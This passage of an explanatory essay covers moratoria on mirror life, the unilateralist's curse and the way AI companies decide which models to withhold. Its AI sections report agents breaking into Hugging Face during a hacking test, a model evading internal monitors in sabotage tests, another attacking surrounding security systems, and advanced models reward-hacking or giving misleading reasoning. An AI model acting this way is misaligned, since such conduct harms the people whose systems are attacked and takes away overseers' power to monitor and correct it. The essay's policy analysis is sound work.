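The least certain claim is that immune systems would fail to detect the bacteria. Some of the sugar chains that help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who supports a moratorium, told Ireland that scientists could test the claim in an ordinary laboratory without bringing mirror life any closer, presumably by exposing immune cells to isolated mirror molecules. Such experiments are worth doing soon. If immune systems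 recognise mirror molecules well, the danger to people would be much smaller, though mirror bacteria might still disrupt ecosystems.

#### The moratorium in 2026

There is no binding global moratorium on creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended one, and several American funders have announced that they won't pay for work aimed at creating it. The strongest measure so far is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so denies it federal money. As of September, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists still disagreed about whether a ban was premature. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines".

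In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) found no group known to be building a mirror organism. But experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years, so nobody has yet had to refrain from building one they could make.

The hard part is deciding which earlier steps to forbid. Biologists are trying to build an ordinary living cell from scratch, and chemists are making larger and larger mirror molecules. Both lines of research are useful, but together they could let someone assemble a mirror cell. Much of the debate concerns the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome in a test tube could produce mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to forbid mirror ribosomes. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept one that was never put into a cell. Banning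 only the final step would burden almost no one, but would leave very little time to stop someone who had completed all the others.

Kalra and colleagues want the United States to start with China and other scientific powers, to share its assessments openly, and to promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects a rival of doing so. That promise would be hard to make about most weapons, but a mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as its enemies, so there would be little point in matching a rival. The danger is that some government might wrongly believe it could control one.

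### The unilateralist's curse

The 38 scientists can persuade their colleagues but can't stop them, and one laboratory that disagreed would be enough for a release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning groups each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release, the risk that at least one does so is 65 per cent. With fifty groups, it is over 99 per cent.

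The cause is similar to the "winner's curse" in auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field, the highest bidder is often the one that most overestimated the amount of oil. Similarly, the group most likely to release a dangerous technology is the one that most underestimates the danger, even if the groups' estimates are right on average.

In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish experiments suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and that April two German chemists wrote to their army about nuclear explosives. American physicists began withholding their papers in 1940, but a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that they had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

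#### Remedies

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three ways to lift the curse, the simplest of which is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. If they can't talk, each can reason that its decision to release will matter only if all the others have held back, and that their restraint is evidence that it has made a mistake. To reduce the chance of a mistaken release from 65 per cent to 10 per cent, each of the ten groups would have to become cautious enough to cut its own chance of error to about 1 per cent.

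The third way is to defer to a group decision even without being convinced by it. If at least two of the ten groups had to agree before a release, the chance of a wrongful release would fall to 26 per cent. If six had to agree, it would be about one in 7,000. These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would all be wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many had to agree.

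Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If a release would be beneficial and each of the ten groups had a 90 per cent chance of recognising this, at least one would object 65 per cent of the time, and the public would lose the benefit.

#### When the dissenter is right

Deference can also suppress people who are right. Zimmermann released PGP against his government's wishes, and most people who study the subject now think the government was mistaken. Pasechnik revealed the Soviet programme alone, and his colleagues would surely have voted against him. A group may be wrong because its members share a bias, fear their employer or have never seen the dissenter's evidence.

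A scientist who thinks mirror life is safe can defer to the group by not making it, and still publish the argument and propose experiments to test it, as the 38 authors have invited people to do. This wouldn't have helped Pasechnik, whose superiors would not have allowed him to argue in public. But he exposed a weapons programme without giving anyone a weapon. It also matters who counts as part of the group. Everyone the Soviet germs could have killed had a stake in the decision, and most of them would have wanted to know about the programme.

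The case for deference is strongest when a mistake would be catastrophic and permanent, and when waiting does little harm. Building a mirror bacterium meets all three conditions. Publishing an encryption program is also permanent, but a mistake would not have ended civilization, and waiting would have left many people's messages exposed.

### What successful restraint has had in common

Sandberg compared many attempts to ban or control technologies and found that they tend to succeed when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private, have strong reasons to want it, and answer to many authorities.

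Nuclear weapons meet the first condition. Human cloning and blinding lasers meet the second, since hardly anybody wanted them. A 2006 American law used the third by forbidding banks to process payments to gambling websites, which was easier than pursuing the websites themselves. Encryption met none of these conditions. Mirror life meets the first two for now, but the UN's advisers warn that progress could make it cheaper, so that a wider range of people could attempt it.

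Sandberg also observes that bans restrain research and business more than crime, because scientists need grants and a good reputation. That favours acting while a technology is still confined to laboratories, but this is also when people know least about it, a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma. Scientists dealt with it fairly well in 1974 with a moratorium on certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, which SRM360 cites as a precedent for restraint. They met the next year at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The pause was short, and researchers had good reason to expect to resume most of the work.

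Sandberg concludes that "none of the bans have been watertight." An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile if it delays a danger until there is a defence, or if each additional holder adds to the risk. It is much less useful against something that could end civilization the first time anyone made it.

### How far the cases can be trusted

A list of successes and failures is a biased sample, because historians write about technologies that caused controversy, and ideas that scientists quietly dropped leave few records. Some famous cases may not be real. Sandberg finds little evidence of a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, though writers often say that one lasted three centuries.

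Other apparent successes may owe little to the ban. A 1977 treaty forbids armies to use the weather as a weapon, and none is known to have done so since, but nobody has found a reliable way to do it. The experiments that scientists paused in 1974 turned out to be much safer than they had feared, so the pause may have prevented no harm, even though everyone respected it. A ban can also look successful because its violators hide well, as the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked in 1985.

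The record is also biased for the most destructive technologies. If people had failed to withhold one and it had ended civilization, nobody would be left to record the failure, so we can't use the record to estimate how often that kind of restraint fails. It is better evidence about delay, and the nuclear case is encouraging in that respect. Governments that wanted the bomb and had the scientists to design one have gone without it for decades because they couldn't get the material or decided that the drawbacks were too great.

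## How AI companies and governments decide which models to withhold

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, so withholding it depends mainly on the company that made it. The first well-known case came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages while it watched for abuse. In August, two outside researchers trained their own replica of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

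Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* recalls that many people thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was overcautious at the time, and later models soon made GPT-2 look harmless. But the public lost little by waiting nine months for a text generator. A more lasting problem was that OpenAI had no published rule about which capabilities would lead it to withhold a model, or what evidence would justify releasing it.

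### Thresholds set in advance

The largest companies have since written such rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, testers can measure it, and people could not have done the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable. Three kinds of capability currently meet these criteria.

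| Capability | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turns them into working attacks without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
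| AI research | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant | The model can fully automate AI research |

To test whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. A group of senior staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them.

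A model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches either threshold, and it decides for itself whether the safeguards are good enough.

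Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also calls for assessing a model's risk before and after safeguards, then deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But Google's misuse thresholds include harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. A model too manipulative for Google to release might therefore cross none of OpenAI's thresholds.

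Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, sorted models into safety levels and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports, with its notes on the levels in an appendix. A risk report can include evidence that a fixed threshold would miss, but it also makes it easier for a company to argue that its latest model is an exception, which fixed thresholds are meant to prevent.

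### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not offer it to the public. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026) so that partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation could use the model to secure critical software, ideally before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

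Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. Simon Willison, a programmer who was not among the trusted partners, found the security risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

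Anthropic released a model of this class to the public, Fable 5, less than three months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model not capable enough to do the dangerous work. Anthropic deliberately made the filter cautious at first, so it also diverted some legitimate research requests.

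By June, Anthropic had come to trust its safeguards, though the capability was no less dangerous. Anthropic had recently found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. In April, then, "too dangerous to release" had meant too dangerous with the safeguards that existed at the time. The model's capability determined how strong the safeguards had to be, and the public could use it only once they were strong enough.

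Anthropic's later models suggest that capability alone does not decide who can use a model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on one cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7 per cent. Anthropic still sells Opus 5.5 to the public, with safeguards on.

The filters, if they work, keep the public from using the model's most dangerous capabilities, but anyone who gets around them can use those capabilities too. The decision to release Fable 5 therefore relied largely on the filters working, which is hard to assess in advance because attackers keep inventing new tricks. Anthropic can at least correct a mistake after release, because it hosts the model itself.

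### Full access for vetted users

Anthropic uses tiered access, in which vetted users get the full capability and everyone else gets a restricted version or nothing. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its models, and life scientists have a separate programme. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to look for misuse. Google gives selected customers, government agencies and security companies early access to its cyber tools through its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises checks to ensure that participants use the tools only for defence and research.

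In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and released it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is closer to Anthropic's decision in April than to its decision in June. Restricting a whole model keeps honest users from using it even for work unrelated to weapons or hacking, but it doesn't depend on a filter recognising every dangerous request.

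Vetting can reduce misuse even if it is bad at spotting criminals, because far fewer people get access. If 50 million people could use a dangerous capability and one in a million misused it each year, there would be about 50 misuses a year. With 5,000 vetted users who were no more trustworthy than anyone else, there would be about one every 200 years.

Withholding a model disadvantages careful people whom the companies don't recognise. A volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of hospitals use may need the best flaw-finding tools as much as a bank does, but may have no employer to vouch for them. Including the Linux Foundation in Project Glasswing helps with this, though most of the other founding partners are very large companies. For people who don't work in the restricted fields, the restrictions can make little difference. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific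 work and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, a gap Anthropic attributes to the safeguards.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating demands

OpenAI was the first company to apply its highest cyber threshold, which it calls Critical. In the summer of 2026, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its security. On August 7, the company also concluded that Astra, a different model still in development, might be Critical.

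OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. In one test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In another, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra, which the framework allows if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists internal precautions such as encrypting copies of the model, monitoring all work in which it used tools, and making sure that staff could stop that work. The public version refuses most dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through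 a programme called Daybreak Blue.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after concluding that Astra might already be Critical, it still described the update as future work. OpenAI did specify safeguards for Astra before releasing it, so it can say that it met the literal terms of its promise. But it decided what a Critical model required when it already had a model to sell that might be Critical, which loses much of the benefit of setting a threshold in advance. The rating did have effects, including stricter security and slower training, though the Hugging Face break-in was partly responsible for them.

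The evidence for Astra's safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried twenty would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and has a team that looks for suspicious accounts, so a successful trick need not lead to a successful attack. These defences may also interrupt honest users' long tasks that have nothing to do with security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

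OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

### Governments

Companies make most of these decisions voluntarily, but governments can intervene. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the American government. The model later became unavailable, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government gave its approval and lifted its export controls.

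The controls on encryption in the 1990s failed largely because people could copy PGP and run it anywhere. Customers never receive a copy of Mythos 5, so a government that can give orders to Anthropic can control access to the model. This makes the restriction much easier to enforce and gives officials a good deal of power over who may use the best tools.

The European Union relies more on general rules. Its AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that advises developers to adopt basic safety measures before they release any general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as these. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly for risks where its own practices go further than the law. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. A model can therefore satisfy the law and still cross one of OpenAI's thresholds.

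### Open-weight models

Companies that host their models can undo a bad release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

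The safeguards that made Fable 5 and Astra acceptable to their makers would not protect an open-weight release, because users can switch off the filters and retrain the model. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Some developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored it. Even people with good intentions can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model to their own work.

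The most durable defence so far is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, since later retraining can't easily bring out knowledge the model never had. Filtering out hazardous biology has made some models much more resistant to misuse without making them worse at other tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information, and one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

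A developer that hosts its model can block a dangerous capability and still offer useful related ones. Someone who publishes weights has to assume that users will eventually gain access to everything the model can do, so the decision to release has to depend on the model's full capabilities. For this reason, Tse and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that an open-weight model be treated as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also proposed that developers be required to test what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by retraining it.

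The proposal sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a "green" model if the risk would be acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. They should restrict access to a "yellow" model or release it in stages, for example by hosting it themselves while they study the risks. They should suspend the release of a "red" model. Z.AI, which helped write the proposal, had already released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened it to more users as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

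Staged release lets a developer learn from how people use a model before releasing its weights, but releasing them is still permanent. Tse and colleagues also make the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand attacks, so the same model could be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. But anyone in the world can download the weights once they are released, so the threshold should arguably reflect the countries with the weakest defences.

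*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also proposes a series of tiers instead of two options. Developers would have to provide credible evidence of safety before making a model more open. The paper points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because the industry has no common standard. Licences do little to make up for this. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

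Without a common standard, restricting a closed model may only delay wider access to its capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, open-weight models would reach capabilities like those of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. The delay is useful mainly if defenders use it to repair software.

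### Models that may never be safe to release

By late 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that better safeguards would always arrive in time. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

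The sources gave two main reasons for their doubts. First, companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and gets a reward when it passes a test. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misconduct, but the most advanced models increasingly omit their reasoning or give a misleading version of it. Anonymous sources can't establish how widespread these doubts are, though OpenAI's published findings about Astra fit the second reason.

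An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because the agents responsible were working for OpenAI and no outsider had misused them. OpenAI later built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI has since cautioned that a lack of failures in tests doesn't show that a model will be reliable everywhere.

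In most older arguments about dangerous technologies, the harm comes from whoever gets hold of them. Locking away a plague recipe works because a recipe does nothing by itself. A model that might attack other systems on its own can do harm before anyone releases it, so withholding it protects people only from malicious users. Keeping the strongest models inside a few companies would also give those companies the kind of monopoly Buterin fears. The spokesperson's argument is therefore a good reason to impose safeguards during training, but it does not show that such a model should be released.

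Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are willing to slow down. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to delays in training a recent model, which left more time for security work. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. But some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

### Limits on capability itself

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of threshold. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that a company that reached a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI argues that all companies need the same rules because one that holds back alone can lose ground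 to its rivals. It wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. That check could be hard to pass, since Astra was already harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI has not said where the limits should be or exactly how a company would pass the checks.

A limit of this kind requires a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*_*N*, then

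perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity on those two words is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that falls fairly steadily as companies train larger models on more text.

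But a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model can hack into a power station or help someone make a pathogen, so the proposal depends heavily on its other tests. If those tests measured dangerous abilities directly, the proposal would be more like the thresholds companies already have, with the important difference that several companies would have to follow the same ones.
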